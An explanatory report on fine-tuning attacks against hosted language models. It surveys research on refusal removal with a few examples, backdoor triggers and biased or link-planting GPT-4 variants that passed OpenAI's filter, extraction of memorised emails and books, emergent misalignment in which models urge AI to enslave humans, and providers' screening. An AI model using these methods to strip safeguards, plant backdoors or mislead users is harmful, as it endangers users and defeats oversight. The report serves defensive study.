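*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies this account with evidence that models' internal states still indicate harm deep into a reply. If one inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through a harmful answer, a simple classifier can detect the harm from the model's internal state, and the signal becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the answer's own tokens. So the shallow part is probably the link between this internal signal and the model's behavior.

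The depth of safety alignment also depends on how a provider trains. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the material in stages. Across three models, the average suppression of the next token over positions 20 to 100 of unsafe replies was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted better when someone else had written the start of a harmful reply.

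They may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama that could refuse even partway through a harmful reply. Fine-tuning on harmful data still worked against it, although in several cases the rate of harmful replies rose less than it did in the original model. A malicious customer can always supply complete harmful replies, and training on them raises the probability of every token that the model was unlikely to produce.

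### How ordinary data can erode refusals

The Alpaca and Dolly results are harder to explain, since nothing in those files opposes a refusal. One hypothesis comes from the first-tokens account. Conversational training makes a model assign high probability to cheerful openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Many ordinary files instead begin directly with the answer, for example a line of database code. The model gives that first token a low probability, so training makes a large update to the opening of the reply. This update may also weaken the model's tendency to open with "I cannot", which sits at the same positions.

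Qi and colleagues tested two ordinary tasks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, turning questions into database queries and summarizing chat conversations. Updates were again largest at the first few tokens. After ten gradient steps, the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% for the queries and 22.1% for the summaries. After more than 600 steps, it was 14.9% and 25.5%. About nine-tenths of the increase therefore came in the first ten steps, which fits a sudden disruption of the first few tokens better than a gradual weakening of the model's safety behavior. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and the timing alone can't confirm it.

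In 2023, Qi and colleagues had suggested two other causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills when they train on something new. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Training on a file of willing answers rewards helpfulness and includes no refusals, so the model shifts toward helpfulness.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell with more training on Alpaca, from 31.8% after one epoch to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, although simple forgetting would be expected to do more damage over time. Qi and colleagues think the longer-trained models may have become worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. That may be part of the explanation, but the phrase count, which ignores answer quality, also fell, from 44.6% to 37.3%. The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is a better explanation for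 Alpaca and Dolly, both collections of willing answers, than for database queries. The causes could also work together, and Qi and colleagues say the disturbance of the first tokens may be a kind of forgetting.

The effect varies a lot, whatever the mechanism. The same database and summary tasks that raised Llama's rate so much barely changed Gemma's, which went from 1.8% to 2.8% and 2.0% respectively. Training on school mathematics problems raised Llama's rate only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The damage in the 2023 experiments also varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusals were weaker. An honest customer therefore has to test the trained model to find out whether its refusals have survived, and a provider can't treat damaged refusals as evidence that a customer is malicious.

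### Where the matter stood by 2026

Both attacks targeted 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, under screening that OpenAI later changed. But in February 2025 the research organization FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning could still remove safety behavior from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for customization.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent measurement, tested nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models with public weights. Earlier studies usually tried one or a few settings per attack. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for every pair of model and attack, then reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The limit matters because very aggressive training can remove much of a model's knowledge along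 with its refusals. Without the limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score dropped from 59% to 18%.

The study measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so an average of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of replies were harmful. At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Worst-case scores for standard models with seven or eight billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 to 0.82 across models, close to the 0.84 of the most effective method, so a malicious actor with the weights has little need for a more sophisticated method.

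Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data still weakens refusals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, the two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The researchers searched for the most harmful settings, so 0.35 probably overstates what a typical honest customer would see.

Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests. With 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training models to withstand tampering helped little. The best of five models trained this way lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with roughly 0.45 for the standard version.

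The attacker in these tests holds the weights, so the 2026 results are little evidence of how often an attack on a hosted service would succeed today. But they do make it unwise for a provider to rely on the model's refusals surviving a customer's training.

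## The 2023 tests of GPT-4's fine-tuning service: what can be harmed, and who

A malicious customer may want a fine-tuned model that does a specific kind of harm, not just one that no longer refuses requests. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, used OpenAI's service to train three such versions of GPT-4. One disparaged Hillary Clinton, one disclosed private email addresses, and one put a chosen web address into the code it wrote. OpenAI's training-data filter, which was active throughout, rejected files of openly harmful examples but accepted the files used to train these three models.

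### How small the tests were

For the Clinton test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on files with 15, 30 or 60 hostile examples, at most 3% of each file. They then asked each model 20 new questions about her and had another version of GPT-4 rate the replies.

| Hostile examples in the file | Positive replies | Neutral replies | Negative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned GPT-4) | 13 | 6 | 1 |
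| 15 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

With 30 examples, every reply was negative, which chance can't explain. The effect of 15 examples is less certain. Negative replies rose from one to six, and assuming the replies are independent, Fisher's exact test (a standard check for small samples) gives about a 9% probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.

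The ratings also measured tone, not truth. Some questions concerned Clinton's email controversy and the Benghazi attack, where a negative reply may be accurate. Better evidence on falsehood comes from another model, which the researchers trained on 20 conspiracy theories and then asked about five others, three times each. Untuned GPT-4 was truthful every time. The fine-tuned model's truthfulness depended heavily on the form of the question. It answered open questions truthfully only once in 15 attempts when they were worded as in the training file, and nine times in 15 when they were worded differently. When asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, it got the yes or no right all 15 times.

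For the email test, the researchers trained GPT-4 on ten real addresses and asked for those of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training file. They asked for each address five times and counted a success if any reply was correct. They confirmed correct addresses for ten of the 20, but eight of those were simple combinations of a name and a domain that anyone could guess. The other two are the main evidence that GPT-4 disclosed something it had memorized. A stranger who got several addresses for one person also wouldn't know which to believe.

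The link test was even smaller. Pelrine and colleagues report that the planted address appeared in three of four attempts. One attempt repeated a question from the training file. In the other three, the researchers asked the same new question, and the model gave the planted address twice, so the evidence that the behavior carried over to new questions comes from a single question. The researchers' summary for general readers, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), counts only those three attempts.

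Tests this small can establish that a harm is possible on a service, but not how reliably a customer could cause it.

### Customers who use the model alone and customers who deploy it

Pelrine and colleagues distinguish harms by who uses the model. A customer who wants dangerous instructions or someone's email address uses it alone, while one who wants to spread falsehoods or malicious links needs other people to use it. In the summary's example stories, Alice builds a supposedly impartial politics chatbot and a coding helper for beginners, and Bob, an innocent user, trusts them.

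The evidence available to the provider depends on whether the customer uses the model alone or deploys it to others. A customer working alone has to ask for what they want, so a classifier that checks requests and replies has something to detect. Once the customer deploys the model, most requests are ordinary questions from honest people, and code with a link in it looks ordinary too. The provider then has to look for evidence in the training file or in patterns across many replies, such as one unfamiliar web address that keeps appearing in unrelated code.

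The person who misuses a model can also be someone other than the customer who fine-tuned it. In another of the stories, Bob is the customer and accidentally weakens his model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Alice, now a drug smuggler, then uses his application to plan a trip.

### People the customer targets

A customer who is the model's only user mostly harms people who never deal with the provider, such as the recipients of a fraudulent email. The provider can read the request and the model's reply, but the customer sends the email, so the provider can't see who receives it or what they lose.

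To measure how much fine-tuning adds to prompting, Pelrine and colleagues put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, first plainly and then with added text meant to draw out an answer. The untuned model fully answered none of the plain requests and 0.8% of those with the added text. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with replies that a public dataset labels as safe, GPT-4 answered 37.3% of the plain requests and 71.2% of those with the added text.

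Another version, also trained on data without openly harmful content, answered only 3.5% of the plain requests but 80.8% of those with the addition. A provider that tested it after training with only plain requests might have released it as safe.

Besides prompting, a malicious customer could retrain a model with public weights, which leaves no records with a provider. Hosted fine-tuning helps the customer most when the provider's model is far more capable than the public ones, and this advantage shrinks as public models catch up. Pelrine and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because it was better at many tasks than any other widely available model.

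All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers played the malicious customer, and Alice is fictional. The experiments don't show whether criminals have used hosted fine-tuning, or how often. Outsiders would probably hear of a case only if the provider disclosed it or a prosecutor brought charges, because the training file, requests and replies are all on the provider's machines.

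### People whose data the base model memorized

Language models memorize some of their training data, which can include people's names and contact details. Providers train their models to refuse requests for such information, but fine-tuning can remove this refusal like any other. Anyone who obtains these details can use them for spam, harassment or fraud, and the people harmed may never have used the model.

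*The Janus Interface* (2023), by Xiaoyi Chen, Rui Zhu and others, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed nearly 70% of the email addresses in a test after fine-tuning on ten examples. Zhu's team also extracted the addresses of more than 30 *New York Times* employees and wrote to one of them, a reporter. The resulting article, which the Oman Observer republished as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), says that 80% of the work addresses were correct, while many of the personal ones were off by a few characters or entirely wrong. Work addresses usually follow a company pattern, so the model may have guessed some of the correct ones. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to reject requests for private information, even when it is publicly available online.

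Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, distinguished memory from guesswork more carefully. They taught six small open models, none with more than about four billion weights, to link people to email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Further training on unrelated text made the addresses harder to retrieve. Fine-tuning on data with no real private records then raised the models' recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses but did not change in a matched model that hadn't, whereas guesswork alone would have helped both. But recovery was much weaker for random pairs, where nothing about the name hints at the address. The researchers also relied on the models' probabilities for individual tokens, which a hosted service may not fully reveal.

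Fine-tuning can also make a model's original training data harder to extract. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that researchers could retrieve 54.9% of the extractable training data from StarCoder2-15B, an open model for writing code, but only 23.5% after fine-tuning. The effect probably depends on what the new data teaches. A file of names and addresses trains the model to look up addresses, whereas new programming data may overwrite some of the old. The same study found that small models in particular can leak the data used to fine-tune them. This also puts people at risk if their details are in the customer's own file and the customer opens the model to others.

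Prompting alone can extract personal data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) recovered training data from ChatGPT this way. According to 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*, 16.9% of the tested outputs contained memorized personal information. The method required no prior knowledge of the training data, but it yielded whatever the model happened to produce. A fine-tuning customer can ask about a particular person, which is more useful to a stalker or a fraudster. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later combined prompting with fine-tuning, recovering thousands of training examples through two attacks that undo a model's safety training.

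Providers have a reasonable chance of noticing a customer who collects personal data, because lists of names and addresses are easy to recognize in a training file, and so are repeated requests for them. OpenAI's filter blocked two of the Janus datasets when Pelrine and colleagues tried them on GPT-4. Judging the damage is harder, since a reply may contain a real address or an invented one. The tests mostly concern email addresses, many of which are already public, as the reporter said of the one in the article, so they are weak evidence about how easily a customer could extract rarer and more sensitive facts.

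### Authors whose books the base model can reproduce

A model harms authors and publishers if it reproduces so much of a book that people no longer need to buy it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes this possible, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through the providers' services, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 through another service. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into prose, a task that a maker of writing software might choose for honest reasons. None of the test books was in the training data.

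To measure recall, the researchers sampled 100 replies for each passage of a test book and looked for runs of at least five consecutive words that also appeared in the book. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall inside any such run, leaving out phrases already in the request. If the replies about a 100,000-word novel contain separate runs of 300, 40 and four words from it, coverage is 0.34%, or 340 words, because the four-word run is too short to count.

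Untuned GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After fine-tuning on one author's books, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by other authors. For some books, coverage reached 85 to 90%, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

The average makes the result look worse than it is. More than three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The score also combines a hundred attempts per passage and uses the real book to find the matches, so a customer without the book would get a mixture of genuine and invented text and couldn't easily separate them. The worst cases are still serious, with runs of 50 words or more covering 68.9% of *Coraline* for fine-tuned GPT-4o, and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Popular books were more exposed, with a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of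 Goodreads ratings and its coverage.

Two control experiments help to show that the text was already in the base model. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on modern ones, but fine-tuning on computer-generated stories brought back almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models had already seen Woolf's novels in their original training, so fine-tuning on them also helped the models recall other books from that training. They also found that instruction training had mostly hidden the text, not erased it, in Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta. Coverage reached 92.0% before instruction training, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% on the books tested afterward, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% with fine-tuning.

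Other researchers had already extracted books by prompting, but they had to give the model text from the book first. After fine-tuning, a description of the plot is enough. Abuse is also harder to recognize from the outside, because the training file can contain old novels and the requests are plot summaries of the kind a novelist might write. Even a suspicious request doesn't reliably show which passage the model will reproduce, since 39.9% of the copied runs longer than 20 words from GPT-4o came from a different passage than the one requested.

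The provider can, however, compare replies with known books. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice naming the book it would have quoted, which lowered some of its scores. Google's filter caught copying that a check of the training file or the request would have missed. It could also protect an honest customer whose writing assistant might otherwise reproduce a novel without the customer noticing.

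### People who use the customer's application

When a customer deploys a harmful model, it can harm users who come to it for help. A programmer who copies code with a malicious link might download ransomware, and a voter who consults a biased chatbot might believe something false about a candidate. Neither has any reason to suspect the model, especially if the customer advertises that it runs on a well-known provider's technology.

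This kind of deception doesn't require fine-tuning. Pelrine and colleagues also built an assistant from unmodified GPT-4, gave it a neutral encyclopedia article as its source, and instructed it in the system prompt to mislead people about Clinton. The assistant told a user who seemed worried about climate change that Clinton's opposition to an oil pipeline showed she was against environmental commitments, but told a user who seemed to think climate change was a hoax that the same fact proved she took it seriously.

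The bias in that assistant came from an instruction sent with each request, so the provider could have found it by reading any one request. After fine-tuning, the bias is in the weights and needs no instruction, so during use the provider can detect it only by noticing that the replies are slanted. But fine-tuning also gives the provider a chance to catch the bias before the model is used, by checking the training file.

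A general test of ability wouldn't reveal the bias. The Clinton model trained on 30 hostile examples scored 83.0% on MMLU, against 82.2% for untuned GPT-4. A post-training evaluation would have to include questions about Clinton to catch the bias, and a provider can't cover every public figure for every customer. Evaluators who read the training file first would know which topics to test.

The provider also receives users' questions through the customer's application, perhaps without knowing who the users are, and doesn't see what the customer promised them. A reply that praises one party may come from a campaign's openly partisan assistant or from a chatbot that claims to be neutral, and the difference is in how the customer advertises it. If harm comes to light, the provider can shut down the model but may have no way to warn the people who have already used it.

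### Users of the unmodified model and other customers

A customer's fine-tuning job doesn't change the base model, so it can affect people who use that model only through what the customer learns. The books that Liu and colleagues recovered were in the base model before any fine-tuning, so a customer who discovers such a weakness learns something about the version everyone else uses. The loss figures that a provider reports during training may also contain clues about the base model that could help someone attack it with prompts. The provider would see the requests in such an attack but might not connect them to an earlier fine-tuning job.

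Other fine-tuning customers could be harmed if a fault in the shared system leaked their files, but none of the experiments here involved such a fault. Honest customers are more likely to be harmed by the provider's response to abuse, if it adds checks, delays releases or withdraws the service.

### The provider's own losses

Fine-tuning attacks can harm the provider even when no crime occurs. The article about the *New York Times* addresses appeared under a headline that named ChatGPT, but the researchers had used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API. The article explains that ChatGPT would normally have refused the same request, but a reader who saw only the headline would blame ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people know. Even if the provider sees the extraction in its records, it may be unable to prevent the publicity.

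Fine-tuning can also expose the provider's secrets, including what it trained its models on, which OpenAI and Google don't fully disclose. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had recovered. About 90% of the passages of more than 150 words had no exact match there, but the figure fell to about 13% when the search ignored differences in capital letters and punctuation. All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. The researchers take this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models had trained on complete pirated copies. The evidence is only suggestive, because the passages could have come from web sources outside the two collections. Still, the researchers gathered it as customers with no inside access, partly by using ordinary commercial services.

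Evidence of this kind could weaken the provider's position in copyright disputes. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of their training data, and Google made a similar statement. In two 2025 cases, against Anthropic and Meta, US courts accepted the training of models on books as fair use, an exception to copyright. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, point out that a key factor was that there was no evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. Fine-tuned models can supply such evidence. A provider could reply that customers had to make a special effort to obtain it, but that reply is less convincing because the study used an ordinary commercial training task.

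## The insecure-code experiments of 2025: narrow training data with broad effects

When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 in 2023, its harmful output roughly matched the training data, so hostile examples about Clinton produced hostile replies about Clinton. *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025 by a team that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans, described a much broader effect. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding examples with security flaws, and it began to give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans when asked about humans and AI, and it recommended violence or fraud when asked how to make money fast. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team found the effect by chance.

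Each training example paired an ordinary programming request with code that contained a vulnerability, such as a gap that lets a stranger send commands to a database, and the reply never mentioned the flaw. To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human interests) and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers (those scoring at least 50 for coherence) that scored below 30 for alignment.

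The rate of misaligned answers was about 20% for GPT-4o after fine-tuning and zero before. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from Alibaba, according to figures from the original study quoted in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). These rates apply to a few questions that leave room for strange answers, so they do not mean that a fifth of everything the fine-tuned GPT-4o writes is hostile.

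### The same code under different requests

In the most informative part of the study, the researchers changed one thing about the training file at a time and compared the results, as The Decoder reports.

| Training file | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no warning to the user | Broadly misaligned |
| Secure code in reply to the same requests | No misalignment |
| The same flawed code, but the user asks for it for educational purposes | No misalignment |
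| Flawed code only when the request contains a chosen signal | Misaligned with the signal, normal without it |

The educational file had the same replies as the harmful one, so flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The only difference was whether users had asked for the flawed code or were put at risk without knowing it. Evans concluded that the intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

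The signal-triggered version is a backdoor, like the one Qi and colleagues planted in 2023. Training files with only 500 different examples had little effect, whereas ten examples had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### The persona explanation

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation for why training a model on one bad habit can give it others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they suggested that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens a malicious character because such a character would be likely to write flawed code, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

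A simplified model shows how this lowers the training loss. Suppose a language model's replies are a mixture of what a careful assistant would write and what a malicious character would write, with weight $w$ on the malicious one:

$$p(y\mid x)=w\,p_{\text{mal}}(y\mid x)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{care}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the malicious character would give a certain flawed reply with probability 0.60, and the careful assistant would give it with probability 0.05. When the weight on the malicious character is $w=0.02$, the flawed reply has probability 0.061 and a loss of about 2.80. Raising $w$ to 0.5 increases the probability to 0.325 and cuts the loss to about 1.12, but the same $w$ also applies to replies about money or boredom. In the educational file, a careful assistant would write the flawed code too, since the user asked for it. If both characters give it probability 0.60, changing $w$ doesn't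 affect the loss, so training doesn't change $w$.

A real model has no single number $w$, so Wang and colleagues looked for something that plays a similar role. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then artificially raised or lowered each one to see whether the model's behavior changed, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

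The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the suppression was almost complete for the insecure-code model but weaker for one trained on bad legal information. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes other features, connected with giving advice, that seem to protect against misalignment, since raising them reduces it but lowering them does little to cause it.

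*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had no refusals to lose, which suggests that erosion is not the full explanation. Erosion may still happen alongside the persona effect. Drake and Eberstadt measured both in Qwen models and found that erosion was large but not specific to misaligned models, while the persona effect was specific to them.

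The persona feature is also only a partial explanation. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the corresponding direction from a misaligned model, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%, so about half the effect remained. In another test, they pushed a model away from that direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. A provider that blocks the persona to prevent misalignment could therefore increase it in some fine-tuning jobs.

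### How far further training reversed the effect

If fine-tuning can strengthen a character, a small amount of good data might weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 flawed examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI puts the number of examples needed at 120, while a table in the research paper lists 200. Both are far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

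Correct health advice worked nearly as well and left a rate of 0.5%, but the model repaired with it still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from another field seems to suppress the spillover without undoing the insecure-code training. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

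Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that such a repair can be misleading. They trained an open model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples restored the model, and it stayed aligned when they repeated the risky training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. This result does not refute the GPT-4o repair, which used different data, but it makes a quick recovery weaker evidence of a lasting one. Durability matters on a hosted service because a customer could retrain a model that the provider had repaired.

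### What the studies of 2026 corrected

Few later studies dispute that the effect exists. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original procedure on the Qwen programming model and found a rate of 6.6%, with a margin of error that includes the original 4.7%. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reproduced it as well, with rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. It used 168 questions from outside the training subject, a much better sample than eight.

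The size of the effect is much less certain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judge models and slightly different cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate also depends on which answers are counted, and Drake and Eberstadt's 6.6% falls to 4.8% if the total includes incoherent answers. These choices can't explain a rise from zero to 20% on GPT-4o, but they make small differences between studies hard to interpret.

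A single misalignment rate also hides which kinds of misbehavior have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviors separately and compares each model with the model it was fine-tuned from and with one given matched harmless training. Models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently, and a low rate could conceal a large shift in one behavior. The study also warns that a judge can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment, because a model that has become less capable overall gives more bad advice.

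The most important correction for hosted services is that the effect depends on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, on the insecure-code file, 3.4% of all answers were misaligned after training a low-rank adapter, compared with 0.3% after updating all the weights. In terms of the mixture formula, full training has enough capacity to learn flawed code as a narrow skill, which raises $p_{\text{care}}$ for those replies and leaves $w$ unchanged. An adapter has less capacity, so strengthening an existing character is an easier way to lower the loss.

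Low-rank adaptation is cheaper than full training, and Microsoft uses it on its service, so the riskier method may also be the more common one. But full training doesn't reliably prevent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers used it throughout and still found the effect in GPT-4o, and Qwen also became misaligned when fully trained on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt studied only one model family and ran some of their tests only once.

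### Why a job's topic does not reveal its effect

A reviewer who sorts training files by subject would classify the insecure code as programming and look no further. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in eight other fields, including car maintenance, mathematics and career advice. In each field, training on 6,000 wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o, while training on 6,000 correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. A reviewer would have to know whether the car advice was correct to catch such a file. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, perhaps partly because obvious mistakes also led to absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent.

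The educational file looks worse than the harmful one because its users openly ask for insecure code, while every request in the harmful file is innocent. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) trained GPT-4o on the harmful, signal-triggered and educational files through OpenAI's service, and the jobs got past the existing safeguards. For most of the malicious files in their study, including files for other attacks, OpenAI's moderation classifier did not flag a single example. Egler and colleagues classed the educational model, which does not show the broad effect, as benign, but acknowledged that someone could use it to obtain working exploits.

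Reinforcement fine-tuning can have the same effect. The reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned in many fields after Wang and colleagues trained it with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers.

A customer could cause the same damage by accident. A company might train a coding assistant on years of its own programs without knowing how many contain vulnerabilities, and that file would closely resemble the one Betley and colleagues used. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, a proportion few honest companies would reach. But for health advice, 25% was enough, and a clinic that trained a model on unchecked forum answers might plausibly reach that. The persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, before the tests detected any misalignment, so a provider that monitors a model's internal activity might get an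 earlier warning than one that only tests its answers.

Training data with no errors can also cause misalignment. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. That is higher than the original result for the Qwen programming model, although the models and scoring differ. Some of what studies report as emergent misalignment may therefore be an ordinary side effect of training on anything unusual. Naturally occurring human-written data was less dangerous in OpenAI's tests, causing broad misalignment only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Most of the strong results come from synthetic files in which every answer is bad, so they show what can happen to a careless customer but not how often it does.

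### Whether such a model is useful to an attacker

These findings are arguably of little practical importance. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave normal answers to open-ended questions four times out of five, and many of its other answers were cartoonishly evil. It still refused harmful requests far more often than a model trained to comply, as The Decoder reports. Rao and colleagues likewise found no strong signal when they tested their misaligned models on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A malicious customer who wants instructions for a crime gains little from a model that offers bad ideas unprompted but declines direct questions, especially since removing refusals takes far fewer examples.

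For that customer, the reply is right. It is less convincing for a customer who deploys the model to other people, because users can receive a harmful answer without making a harmful request. If one in five answers to open questions is misaligned, a user who asks five such questions has about a two in three chance of getting at least one misaligned answer, assuming the answers are independent. Training on bad advice can also produce higher rates of misalignment than training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues cite another team's models, some with as few as 14 billion weights, that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent. In their own experiments, models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice, while those trained on insecure code more often talked about control or violated privacy.

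Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. On a hosted service, only the provider sees those activations, so a customer would have to use trial and error to find the questions that draw misaligned answers.

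A customer who wants to harm users can also do so more directly, through the narrow behavior that the file teaches. A coding assistant that leaves databases open to intruders is useful to a criminal even without broad misalignment. The broad misalignment may be a disadvantage, since users are likely to report an assistant that praises Hitler but may never notice a missing security check. The signal-triggered version reduces the risk of being reported, because the model behaves normally until someone includes the signal.

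## How OpenAI, Microsoft and other providers screen fine-tuning jobs

A provider can stop a malicious customer by checking the account, the uploaded file or the trained model, by blocking the model's release, or by restricting its later use. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon run the four big services, and none of them publishes a complete description of its screening, so outsiders have to piece it together from help pages, error messages and billing terms.

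### Who may start a job

Providers do little to vet customers before the first fine-tuning job. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, which anyone can create for free, and a user role that the customer's own organization assigns. The role can keep a junior employee from training a model, but not a malicious customer who owns the subscription. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* starts with preparing a data file and has no step where customers apply for access or explain their purpose.

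Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. It has a small additional requirement for models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. An account must first submit a form with details of its use case, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes*. A customer can lie on the form, but a provider can still compare the false statement with the training file and later requests. When Anthropic opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, on Bedrock, customers had to request access from AWS, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Fine-tuning became generally available four months later.

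OpenAI now has the strictest rule because it accepts no new fine-tuning customers. The rule does not affect malicious customers who already had access.

### Checks on the uploaded file

For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files when the customer starts a job, rather than at upload. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay, which helps honest customers who run the same data with several settings. But this means that OpenAI approves the file and not the job, even though the customer can change the grader between jobs.

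Microsoft checks training files for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the data contains any of these above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Customers can't change the level, and Microsoft doesn't state what it is.

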